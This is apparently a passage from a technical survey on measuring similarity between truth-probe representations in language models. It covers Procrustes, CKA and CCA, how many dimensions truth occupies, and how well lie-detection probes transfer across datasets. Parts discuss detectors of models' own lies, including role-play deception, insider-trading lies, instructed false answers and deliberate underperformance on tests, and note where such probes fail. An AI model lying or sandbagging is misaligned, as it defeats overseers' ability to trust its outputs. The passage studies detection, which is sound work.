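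### Procrustes distance: what remains after the best rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of points, one per statement, and rotates one cloud onto the other. In Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), the researchers first center both tables and scale them so that their squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance is then

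min ‖X − YR‖² = 2 − 2 Σ sᵢ,

where R ranges over rotations and reflections and the sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. The derivation is the same as for the distance between two bases, with XᵀY in place of AᵀB. When one table has fewer columns, adding columns of zeros makes the sizes match. The squared distance runs from 0 to 2, and for one direction each it is 2 − 2|ρ|, where ρ is the score correlation.

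Procrustes distance has the same invariances as CKA once the tables have been scaled. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that Procrustes sums the singular values of the cross-covariance, while CKA sums their squares. A moderately strong shared pattern therefore counts for more in the Procrustes distance. The same paper proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error after rescaling, so the two measures can disagree seriously only at lower CKA values.

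*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also lists a variant that applies the best rotation and then averages the cosine between each example's two positions. Since each statement has its own cosine, a researcher could check whether, say, negated statements fit worse than the rest.

If the activations vary equally in every direction and there are enough statements, all these measures depend only on the principal angles. The canonical correlations become the cosines of the angles. CKA becomes the sum of squared cosines divided by √(pq), the score Fang and colleagues use. For subspaces of equal dimension, the squared Procrustes distance becomes 2 minus twice the mean cosine. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the choice between comparing angles and comparing coordinates matters.

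### Close subspaces with little in common

Probes can also point in nearly the same direction and have almost uncorrelated scores, the reverse of the example with perpendicular probes. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances 0.0001, 1 and 1, and two probes have weights (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0.99, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.01 because the coordinate they share hardly varies, despite its large weight. Someone who compared only the directions would wrongly conclude that the probes were interchangeable.

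The measures can disagree even more when they compare whole subspaces. Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions, the tenth direction of one is perpendicular to the tenth of the other, and the statements' scores along these eleven directions are uncorrelated with one another. The scores have a variance of 0.001 along each shared direction and 1 along each of the other two.

| Measure | Value | Value for identical subspaces |
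|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine of the principal angles | 0.90 | 1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.90 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 1.98 | 0 |

CCA uses the data but does not help here, because it rescales every direction before comparing. Whether 0.90 or 0.00001 is the better answer depends on which directions separate true statements from false ones. If the nine weak directions do, the subspaces share their truth signal and CKA fails to detect it. The high values are misleading if those directions contain only noise. None of the five numbers is computed from the labels, so the researcher has to test a probe restricted to the shared directions.

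Measures have also given conflicting results of this kind on real models. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They compared the two resulting subspaces on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The mean principal angle was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in later ones, close to the 88.7 degrees for random subspaces. CKA between the activations projected onto each subspace stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, while random subspaces scored up to about 0.2.

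Part of that CKA probably comes from overlapping labels. On TruthfulQA, the probe for the correct answer favoured the model's own choice on about 62% of questions, and scores that track overlapping labels will correlate even if the model computes them separately. The random baseline also shows that subspaces at almost 89 degrees to each other can have a CKA near 0.2, because a few strong directions affect the coordinates in both.

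### Too few statements

CCA can't measure similarity when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are statements. With 1,500 statements and 4,096 columns of activations, some linear combination of the columns can normally reproduce any list of scores that averages zero. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even after shuffling the statements in one table. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same value for all representations this wide, so a refinement of CCA can avoid the problem only by giving up that invariance.

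The problem starts well before that point. Because canonical correlations are principal cosines in the space of score lists, the random baseline from principal angles carries over, with n − 1 in place of the dimension of activation space. For unrelated Gaussian coordinates, the expected mean squared correlation is q/(n − 1), where q is the larger of the two dimensions. This is a negligible 0.01 for two ten-dimensional subspaces and 1,001 statements, but 0.82 for two complete 4,096-dimensional layers and 5,000 statements. The largest correlation needs more care because it is already about 0.6 for two unrelated 100-dimensional representations and 1,000 statements. SVCCA and projection onto a small truth subspace both lower the baseline by reducing the number of dimensions.

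CKA and Procrustes have a milder version of the same bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the values of both measures for unrelated representations grow with the ratio of dimensions to examples. For independent Gaussian data on n statements, with the same participation ratio D in both tables, CKA is about D/(n + D). With 1,500 statements, that is 0.73 if all 4,096 dimensions vary equally, but only 0.06 if D is 100.

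The usual formula for CKA is biased, partly because it compares each example with itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) offers a correction, but some bias will remain, because Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They study a distance that subtracts one table of similarities from the other instead of forming a ratio. The square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator, but the distance changes if one representation is rescaled.

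Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one table many times, recompute the score each time, and count a similarity only to the extent that it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, that score must be compared with the best match from each shuffle, because the maximum of 1,024 chance scores (32 layers against 32) is higher than a typical one.

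Shuffling is too easy a test for two subspaces of the same activations, because it destroys every relation between the tables, including the correlation that uneven variance creates between any two random directions. Comparing the subspaces with random ones, as Park and colleagues do, is a stricter test.

### Strong directions and outliers

Ding and colleagues measured how much of a representation can be deleted before CKA detects the change. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, one at a time, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They compared CKA and Procrustes with projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the activations.

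| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passed the threshold | Accuracy of a sentiment probe by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Chance accuracy was 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before the loss was detectable with CKA. The probe classified sentiment rather than truth, but the same can happen with any property that a probe reads partly from weak directions. A high CKA between two complete layers is therefore poor evidence that they represent truth in the same way.

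CKA can also be low when the same probe works well on both sets of activations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took an image classifier's last-hidden-layer activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. One linear classifier labelled both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy, yet CKA between them fell towards 0. Moving a single image's activation far enough had a similar effect.

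Their theorem shows that if half of the points move, then as the distance grows, CKA tends to √D times the squared length of the unmoved half's mean, divided by the average squared length of all the points. Suppose that the gap between the means of true and false statements accounts for 2% of the total variance, that D is 25, and that the true statements move. CKA then falls to 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Whether this is a failure depends on the question. The old probe still works, but the two groups now lie much further apart, so a researcher studying how prominent truth is would want the measure to change.

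Davari and colleagues also retrained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values. They made all its layers look alike, or all look different, under CKA, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4–85.5%. Ordinary training doesn't aim for particular CKA values, so this result shows that CKA can mislead, but not how often it does.

Comparing only the truth subspaces removes much of the unrelated variance, but a single strong direction within a subspace or a few unusual statements can still dominate the CKA score. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme statements takes little compute and shows how much the score depends on them.

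### Tests against known differences

Kornblith and colleagues made the main case for CKA with a matching test. They trained ten image networks that differed only in their random seeds, then checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA and SVCCA found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The measures differed much less on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. All of them did reasonably well, and the mean squared CCA correlation was among the best.

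Ding and colleagues asked for more than matching layers. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, and computed how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and on each measure. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. These are the rank correlations for language models:

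| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unfamiliar inference problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Problems with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Problems with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

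Procrustes always performed close to the best measure, which is a reason to report it alongside CKA. The differences in the last two rows matter more for truth research, but none of the measures tracked them well. Similar representations on familiar text are therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike on unfamiliar text.

Later work has not shown any one measure to be clearly best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a test that feeds one image network's activations into another through a fitted connection, and found that the two can give considerably different results. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between examples, to 27 representations. The measures agreed on the coarse ordering, but much of that agreement came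 from the large gap between trained models and controls. Without the controls, they disagreed substantially. In a truth study that includes random subspaces or an untrained model, the measures may likewise all agree without showing which of the real subspaces are closest.

### Which measure for which question

The choice of measure depends on what a study wants to know about truth.

| Question | Measure | What to check |
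|---|---|---|
| Do two truth probes rank these statements alike? | Covariance-weighted cosine, with its sign | Correlation within the true and within the false statements; results for each polarity |
| Do two truth subspaces contain the same directions? | Principal angles | Whether the statements vary along the shared directions |
| Can the scores in one subspace be matched by scores in the other? | CCA | Many more statements than dimensions; a probe on the matched directions |
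| Do the strongest patterns in two layers match? | SVCCA | Whether a truth probe still works after the cut |
| Are the same statements close together in both representations? | Linear CKA | Orthonormal coordinates, outliers and random subspaces |
| Do the statements keep their arrangement, apart from a rotation? | Procrustes distance | Scaling, and random subspaces |
| Do both probes place true above false? | AUROC of each probe, by polarity | Labels for both affirmative and negated statements |

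## How many dimensions truth takes up in controlled statement sets

Before comparing two truth subspaces, a researcher has to decide how many dimensions each one has. Published counts range from zero to eight. The studies count different things, and some of their methods return two or more dimensions even when the data contain only one difference between true and false. The best-known count is two, from Bürger and colleagues, who varied topic, polarity and grammatical form separately.

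### The statement sets

The study began with six lists of affirmative statements: 1,496 on the locations of cities, 354 on Spanish-English translations, 186 on chemical symbols, 164 on animal classes, 406 on the home countries of inventors, and 561 on assorted scientific facts. All but the scientific facts follow a fixed template. Inserting "not" into each statement produced six negated lists.

They also joined pairs of statements on the same topic with "and" or "or", making 500 of each kind per topic. For the "and" sentences, each statement had a 71% chance (1/√2) of being true, so that about half of the combined sentences were true. They translated the first 50 statements of each affirmative list, and their negations, into German. This gave 36 lists, covering six topics in six forms.

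### Fitting two directions

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of an affirmative or negated statement as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μᵢ is the average activation of list i, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses under negation. Least squares fits both vectors together by minimizing the total squared distance between the approximated and actual activations. Every topic contributes the same number of statements.

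Setting p to +1 and then to −1 gives the truth direction for each polarity:

t_A = t_G + t_P (affirmative) and t_N = t_G − t_P (negated).

The vectors t_A and t_N are each half the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements, for affirmative and negated statements respectively. When the data contain equal numbers of true and false, affirmative and negated statements, the least-squares solution is t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2. t_G is then also half the difference of means over the whole mixture, so a difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data finds the general direction.

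The researchers fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, unlike t_P.

Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P to t_A and t_N, which span the same plane and might seem a more natural choice. They did so because of number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". True and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P, so the model does not seem to treat comparisons as either affirmative or negated.

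### Counting components

The dimension count comes from a principal component analysis. The researchers first subtracted each list's average, which removes differences in topic and wording. They then averaged the true and the false statements of each list separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. Six topics give twelve averages per statement type, but the two averages from each list always point in opposite directions, so only six are independent. All 36 lists together would provide only 36 independent vectors.

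For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. With negated statements added, the first two components explained more than 60%, and they had cosines of 0.98 with t_G and 0.97 with t_P. Adding the "and", "or" and German sentences produced no third component of comparable size. In the raw activations, before averaging, these two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

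Noise alone would not produce this pattern. Six unrelated vectors of equal length would give six components holding 17% each, and with twelve such vectors, any two components would together hold 17%.

The first component can dominate even when the topics agree only loosely. If six vectors have equal lengths and every pair has cosine c, the first component's share is (1 + 5c)/6. A share of 60% corresponds to c = 0.52, or an angle of about 59 degrees between the truth directions of any two topics. A researcher who compared only two of these directions could easily conclude that the topics have separate truth features.

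The analysis could also miss a small third dimension. For example, the six lists of "and" sentences might share an extra direction one fifth as long as t_A. Given the topic differences just calculated, its component would be only about a quarter larger than the components for single topics, so it would be hard to notice on a plot.

A further test suggests that some truth-related structure lies outside the plane of t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues projected this plane out of the training activations and fitted a new truth direction. When trained on city statements, this direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. When they added "and" sentences to the training data, the new direction also worked on "and" and "or" sentences about other topics. Noise in the training data could not generalize to new topics like this. The researchers consider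 the extra structure minor, since t_G already handles those sentences well, and claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. They found a similar plane in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B.

### What the lie-detection scores add

The same study introduces a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It scores each activation along t_G and along a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements regardless of their truth. A logistic regression on the two scores then classifies the statement as true or false. The polarity direction is different from t_P and adjusts the threshold, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cutoffs. TTPD therefore uses only one of the two truth dimensions, t_G.

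For a more realistic test, the researchers gave LLaMA3-8B 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Each scenario had one version with a reason to lie and one without. One researcher sorted the 208 replies by hand, leaving 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The comparison includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels.

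| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on clear role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

These scores support t_G but are weak evidence about the number of dimensions. On balanced training data, the difference-of-means direction is nearly the same as t_G, so the threshold probably explains why TTPD scores about three points higher than that direction. Lying also mostly coincided with having a reason to lie. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with such a reason, which is too few to tell whether a detector responds to the lie or to the incentive.

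The two-dimensional approach gave no benefit on a harder test. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) applied a truth-and-polarity probe to four kinds of lies told by language models, such as denying knowledge of a user's gender. The probe's average AUROC was 0.48, against 0.47 for logistic regression. Both are near chance, but probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93.

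### Perpendicular probes in one plane

The directions t_A and t_N both lie in the truth plane. They have the same form as g + p and g − p, the gaps between true and false city statements, so they are perpendicular whenever t_G and t_P are equally long.

The same thing can happen with datasets that mix the polarities. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have length 1, and half of the statements of each polarity are true. If a fraction f of the statements is affirmative, the difference of means is

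δ = 2f(t_G + t_P) + 2(1 − f)(t_G − t_P) = 2[t_G + (2f − 1) t_P].

A dataset that is 90% affirmative gives the direction t_G + 0.8 t_P, and one that is 10% affirmative gives t_G − 0.8 t_P. The cosine between them is (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64) = 0.22, which is an angle of 77 degrees. Two researchers using the same model, layer and topics could therefore get nearly perpendicular probes just because one dataset contains more negations.

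Splitting each dataset by polarity solves the problem. Each researcher then estimates both t_A and t_N, and the two planes have principal angles of zero, apart from noise. True and false statements should also be balanced within each polarity. If most of the negated statements are true, for example, δ includes some of the difference between negated and affirmative sentences, which may lie outside the truth plane.

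Comparing subspaces can cause the opposite error. t_G and t_P each have a principal angle of zero with the truth plane, but without noise they classify every negated statement in opposite ways. In this case, the cosine between them, which is 0, is a better indication that they differ.

Many other directions in the plane have the same defect. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, a direction at an angle φ from t_G separates affirmative statements in proportion to cos φ + sin φ and negated ones in proportion to cos φ − sin φ. Once φ passes 45 degrees in either direction, which is the case for half of the lines through the plane's origin, the probe ranks false statements above true ones for one polarity. A study that places its probe in a known truth plane therefore still has to report the AUROC for each polarity.

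### Finding the polarity-sensitive direction without polarity labels

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reproduces the two-direction structure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a different method. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, which means that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G if t_G and t_P are perpendicular. The affirmative direction, t_A, had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated facts.

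Vicidomini then looked for the same structure without polarity labels. The method takes pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one statement's activation from the other's. A singular value decomposition of these differences gives the direction along which they are largest overall. On a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G.

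The two-direction model predicts this result. When there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs and t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the singular directions are t_G and t_P themselves, with the longer one first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P is longer and comes first. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the first component was t_G, which suggests that t_G is longer there and that t_A and t_N have a positive cosine. The two studies used different models, layers and statements, but the cosine between affirmative and negated probes can evidently be positive or negative while the same kind of plane is present.

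Vicidomini also proves that the decomposition does not depend on which statement in each pair is true, since a difference and its negative contribute equally. The decomposition can therefore identify the plane without truth labels. It can't identify which axis is the general one, because swapping the true and false labels in every negated pair turns t_N into −t_N, which exchanges t_G and t_P. Identifying the general axis requires at least one labelled pair of each polarity.

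Within a single polarity, one dimension was enough. On 45 pairs of common affirmative facts, the first singular direction had an AUROC of 0.938, and adding the second gave 0.931. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of true and altered factual claims, the scores were 0.792 and 0.795. Logistic regression on the full activations did better, with 0.989 on the common facts and 0.854 on CounterFact. It also scores statements along a single direction, so these gaps show that the first singular direction is not the best one. They do not require a second truth dimension, although Vicidomini interprets such gaps as a sign that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows the facts less well.

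### Four other counts

Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions, mostly without varying polarity. To test how complex a classifier needs to be, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, varied the number of dimensions available to a classifier of correct and incorrect answers, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of a hallucination detector's performance comes from the difference between two averages. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for true and false to find out whether the two are opposite ends of one axis. The lowest count comes from Kumar (2026), who tested in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* whether the differences between honest and deceptive replies form a subspace at all.

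| Study | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Main components shared by truth differences across topics and sentence forms | At least 2 |
| Vicidomini | Singular directions that help classify statements of one polarity | 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | Dimensions at which a classifier performs best | 2 to 8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Directions to remove before a linear probe falls to chance | 1 |
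| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Effective rank of an "is true" and an "is false" probe | 1.73 or 1.93 |
| Kumar | Components larger than in a permutation test | 0 |

### Extra dimensions from covariance

Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), which picks the direction whose scores have the highest covariance with the label, removes what those scores account for, and repeats the search on the remainder. They applied it to 11 models, using the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. Every model did best with two to eight dimensions. The table shows AUROC values on three of the models for PLS and for logistic regression on all dimensions, regularized to penalize large weights.

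| Model | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | Best PLS result | 32 dimensions | Logistic regression, all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 (5 dimensions) | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 (2 dimensions) | 0.939 | 0.95 |

Going from one dimension to the best number raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 in every model. A gain this consistent is unlikely to be noise, but it can occur without a second truth feature. For a true/false label, the first PLS direction is the difference of means, δ. With unlimited data, later directions add Σδ, Σ²δ and so on, where Σ is the covariance matrix. In the earlier two-coordinate example, PLS has an AUROC of 0.92 with one dimension and 0.99 with two, so choosing the number with the higher AUROC gives two dimensions even though there is only one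 truth difference.

The exact position of the peak is also uncertain. Two dimensions come within 0.025 of the best result in every model, while the full probes' scores vary by 0.01 to 0.04 from one part of the data to another. Scores decline beyond eight dimensions, probably because PLS overfits with only 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset. Cho and colleagues instead regard the decline as evidence that the remaining directions carry no information about correctness, but logistic regression on all dimensions matches or beats the best PLS result in ten of the 11 models.

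Results from larger datasets support this explanation. Lee and colleagues used between 4,135 and 20,000 examples per dataset, and their average AUROC rose from 0.910 with two PLS dimensions to 0.941 with five and 0.952 with logistic regression on all dimensions (the full probe). Three PLS dimensions did better than the full probe with 200 examples or fewer, but worse with 500 or more. The best number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the number of labeled examples.

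Lee and colleagues also tested the covariance explanation directly, on three models and three datasets. A classifier that used only δ had an average AUROC of 0.834. Linear discriminant analysis, which replaces δ with Σ⁻¹δ, raised this to 0.920, with the covariance estimate stabilized by shrinking it towards a simpler matrix. That is about 73% of the way to the 0.952 of regularized logistic regression. Both methods score along a single direction, so neither improvement needs a second dimension. A small neural network, which could have used curved boundaries, changed the result by at most 0.002.

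Removing δ lowered detection to 0.499. The theorem in *LEACE* guarantees nearly this result for any dataset with two classes, even in a model with ten truth dimensions, so the drop is not strong evidence for a single dimension.

None of these numbers conflicts with the plane that Bürger and colleagues found. Cho and colleagues did not test negation, and they note that a classifier using only the distances to the two class averages performs about as well as a trained probe. They also estimate how many dimensions an intervention needs to change the model's behaviour, which is a separate quantity.

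### A third class adds a dimension

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that "true" and "false" are not opposite ends of one axis. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each statement is labeled true, false or neither, and the "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". One probe separates true statements from the other two classes, and another separates false statements from the other two.

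If the two probes were exact opposites, their cosine would be −1 and the matrix with the two directions as columns would have a rank of 1. The measured rank was 2, but that is uninformative, since the slightest noise is enough to produce it. The effective rank is more useful because it takes the sizes of the singular values into account. By the usual definition, each singular value is divided by their sum to give a share qᵢ, and

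effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

The effective rank is 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. It falls slowly, so two directions of equal length with a cosine of −0.95 still have an effective rank of 1.49. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report 1.73 for a standard classifier that reads only the last token, and 1.93 for their own method, which reads every token and learns which ones matter. For directions of equal length, these values correspond to cosines of about −0.82 and −0.50.

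Including the third class could be enough to produce such values. Suppose the three class means form an equilateral triangle, and each probe points from the midpoint of the other two means to its own class mean. The "is true" and "is false" directions are then 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 and an effective rank of 1.93. The actual probes are more complicated, so the exact match may be a coincidence. But with only true and false statements, "true against the rest" and "false against the rest" would be the same task with the labels reversed, and a difference-of-means method would give exactly opposite directions.

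Noise that differs between the two probes would also move the cosine from −1 towards 0, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the method with the less opposed directions generalized better to other datasets. The most natural reading is that statements about unknown things lie off the line between true and false, which adds a dimension for whether the model has any relevant knowledge. This dimension is different from t_P, which describes how truth interacts with negation.

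### Why the count of zero is not evidence against a subspace

Kumar studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes using only the first principal component of the activations had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, and probes using five components had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Kumar concludes that deception is not a single direction, but ordinary linear probes, which each use a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data. Principal components are ordered by variance, and one useful direction can be spread over many of them. For example, if a probe's weight vector has equal parts of ten components, all ten are needed to reproduce it.

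Kumar got the count of zero from a permutation test on the differences between paired activations, reversing the signs of these differences at random 1,000 times. No component of the real data was larger than the 95th percentile of the permuted data in any of the models.

The outcome follows almost entirely from the design of the test. As in Vicidomini's proof, reversing the sign of a difference d leaves its contribution ddᵀ unchanged. If the analysis does not subtract the mean, the real and permuted data therefore have identical components. If it does subtract the mean, it removes the consistent difference between honest and deceptive replies from the real data, but almost nothing from the permuted data, where the reversed signs make the mean nearly zero. The real components then cannot be much larger than the permuted ones. All eight ratios that Kumar reports for the first component are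 between 0.798 and 1.000, which fits this account. The test would therefore return a count of zero even if deception had a clear low-dimensional structure.

A better comparison would use differences between two honest replies to the same question. These replies vary in wording but not in honesty, so wording alone would not explain components that are larger in the honest-deceptive differences. Even then, those components might not represent truth. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" replies in the main dataset, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. In the two models where Kumar checked these replies separately, the probes detected them just as well as they detected actual lies, which suggests that the probes respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to the falsehood of the answer.

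## Truth probes trained on different datasets

Researchers have trained truth probes on controlled lists of statements, and also on trivia, maths problems, ethical judgements and models' own lies. Probes trained on different datasets often have low cosine similarity and fail on each other's data. Some researchers conclude that language models represent truth separately for each kind of task. Others argue that models have a general truth direction as well as specialized ones, and that training on a single dataset can easily miss the general one.

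### The case for separate representations

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the fullest case for separate representations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions from seven datasets. NQ and SimpleQA test general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD questions come with a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic problems. The model answered each question, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last layer's activations at the end of the answer. These probes detect whether the model's own answer is right, whereas the probes in the statement studies detect whether a given sentence is true.

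Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The TriviaQA and NQ probes were an exception, with a cosine above 0.7, and they transferred well to each other's datasets. Across all pairs, the cosine correlated at 0.59 with how close a probe came to performing as well as the target dataset's own probe, so it accounted for 35% of the variation in transfer. Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar patterns, with even lower cosines.

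Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. These classified about as well as ordinary probes, but those trained on different datasets used nearly disjoint sets of coordinates. The overlap was above 30% between TriviaQA and NQ and below 15% for most other pairs. A probe trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, and a nonlinear classifier made of 16 small networks did no better.

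Their most important test compares a direction with a whole subspace. For each dataset, they took the weight vectors θ₁, …, θ₆ of the other six probes and trained a new probe of the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆,

using the target dataset's own labels to choose the six coefficients. This allows any direction in the span of the other probes. If the seven probes were merely different directions in one small subspace, some combination should come close to the target's own probe. The constrained probe still did worse. The usual objection to low cosines, that two perpendicular probes can lie in the same truth plane, therefore doesn't explain this result.

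### Other explanations for the low overlap

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, far from the near-zero cosines of random directions in a space this large. "Orthogonal" is therefore too strong a word for many of these pairs. It also matters how high the cosine could have been. Suppose that two probes trained on separate samples of dataset 1 have a cosine of r₁, and two trained on separate samples of dataset 2 have a cosine of r₂. If the errors in the probes are independent,

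observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂).

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, probes trained on two datasets with the same underlying direction would have a cosine of only 0.5. A cosine of 0.4 between probes for different tasks is therefore evidence of a difference only if repeated probes for the same task have a much higher cosine with each other.

Two sparse probes can use disjoint coordinates and still detect the same thing, so a lack of overlap is weak evidence that they detect different things. When many coordinates carry the same information, the sparsity penalty keeps a few and drops the rest, and a small change in the data can alter the selection. Within single datasets, Lee and colleagues found that only four of the 20 most important coordinates were the same across different parts of the data. They also found that a probe on 100 randomly chosen coordinates still reached an AUROC of 0.840.

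The span test's result is harder to attribute to other causes, but logistic regression can produce it even when truth is fully shared. Suppose seven datasets have the same difference of means, 2 units along one coordinate, where the noise has variance 1. In each dataset, a different extra coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a correlation of 0.8 with that noise. The best probe for a dataset then has a weight of 1 on the shared coordinate and −2 on that dataset's extra coordinate, which corrects for some of the noise. Because each probe uses a different extra coordinate, any two of them have a cosine of only 0.2. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.87 on the others, and the best combination of six probes reaches only 0.91 on the seventh dataset.

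Repeating the test with differences of means would avoid this problem, because they involve no noise correction. Lee and colleagues compared differences of means and found evidence favouring separate representations. The cosine was only about 0.12 across TruthfulQA, a set of dialogues from the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this low value, because each dataset had thousands of examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of a source text, have different directions.

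But how researchers build a dataset can matter as much as the type of error. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues compared TruthfulQA's ready-made answers with the model's own answers to questions from the same benchmark. The difference-of-means directions from the two sets of answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095, and the direction from the ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's answers. Each question comes with both correct and incorrect ready-made answers, so topic largely cancels out of their difference of means. The model's correct and incorrect answers belong to different questions, so their difference of means also reflects how hard each question is for the model. Azizian and colleagues' labels have the same property, and what makes a question hard probably differs between biology and arithmetic.

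### Transfer between kinds of truth and kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* makes the main argument against treating failed transfer as proof of separate representations. It uses ten datasets, and its main experiments are on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five datasets cover different kinds of truth, which the paper calls definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Some of their false statements insert "not", some change a number and others substitute a wrong detail, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one kind of edit. Three other datasets, taken from earlier work, contain lies in role-play, lies about insider trading, and deliberate underperformance on tests.

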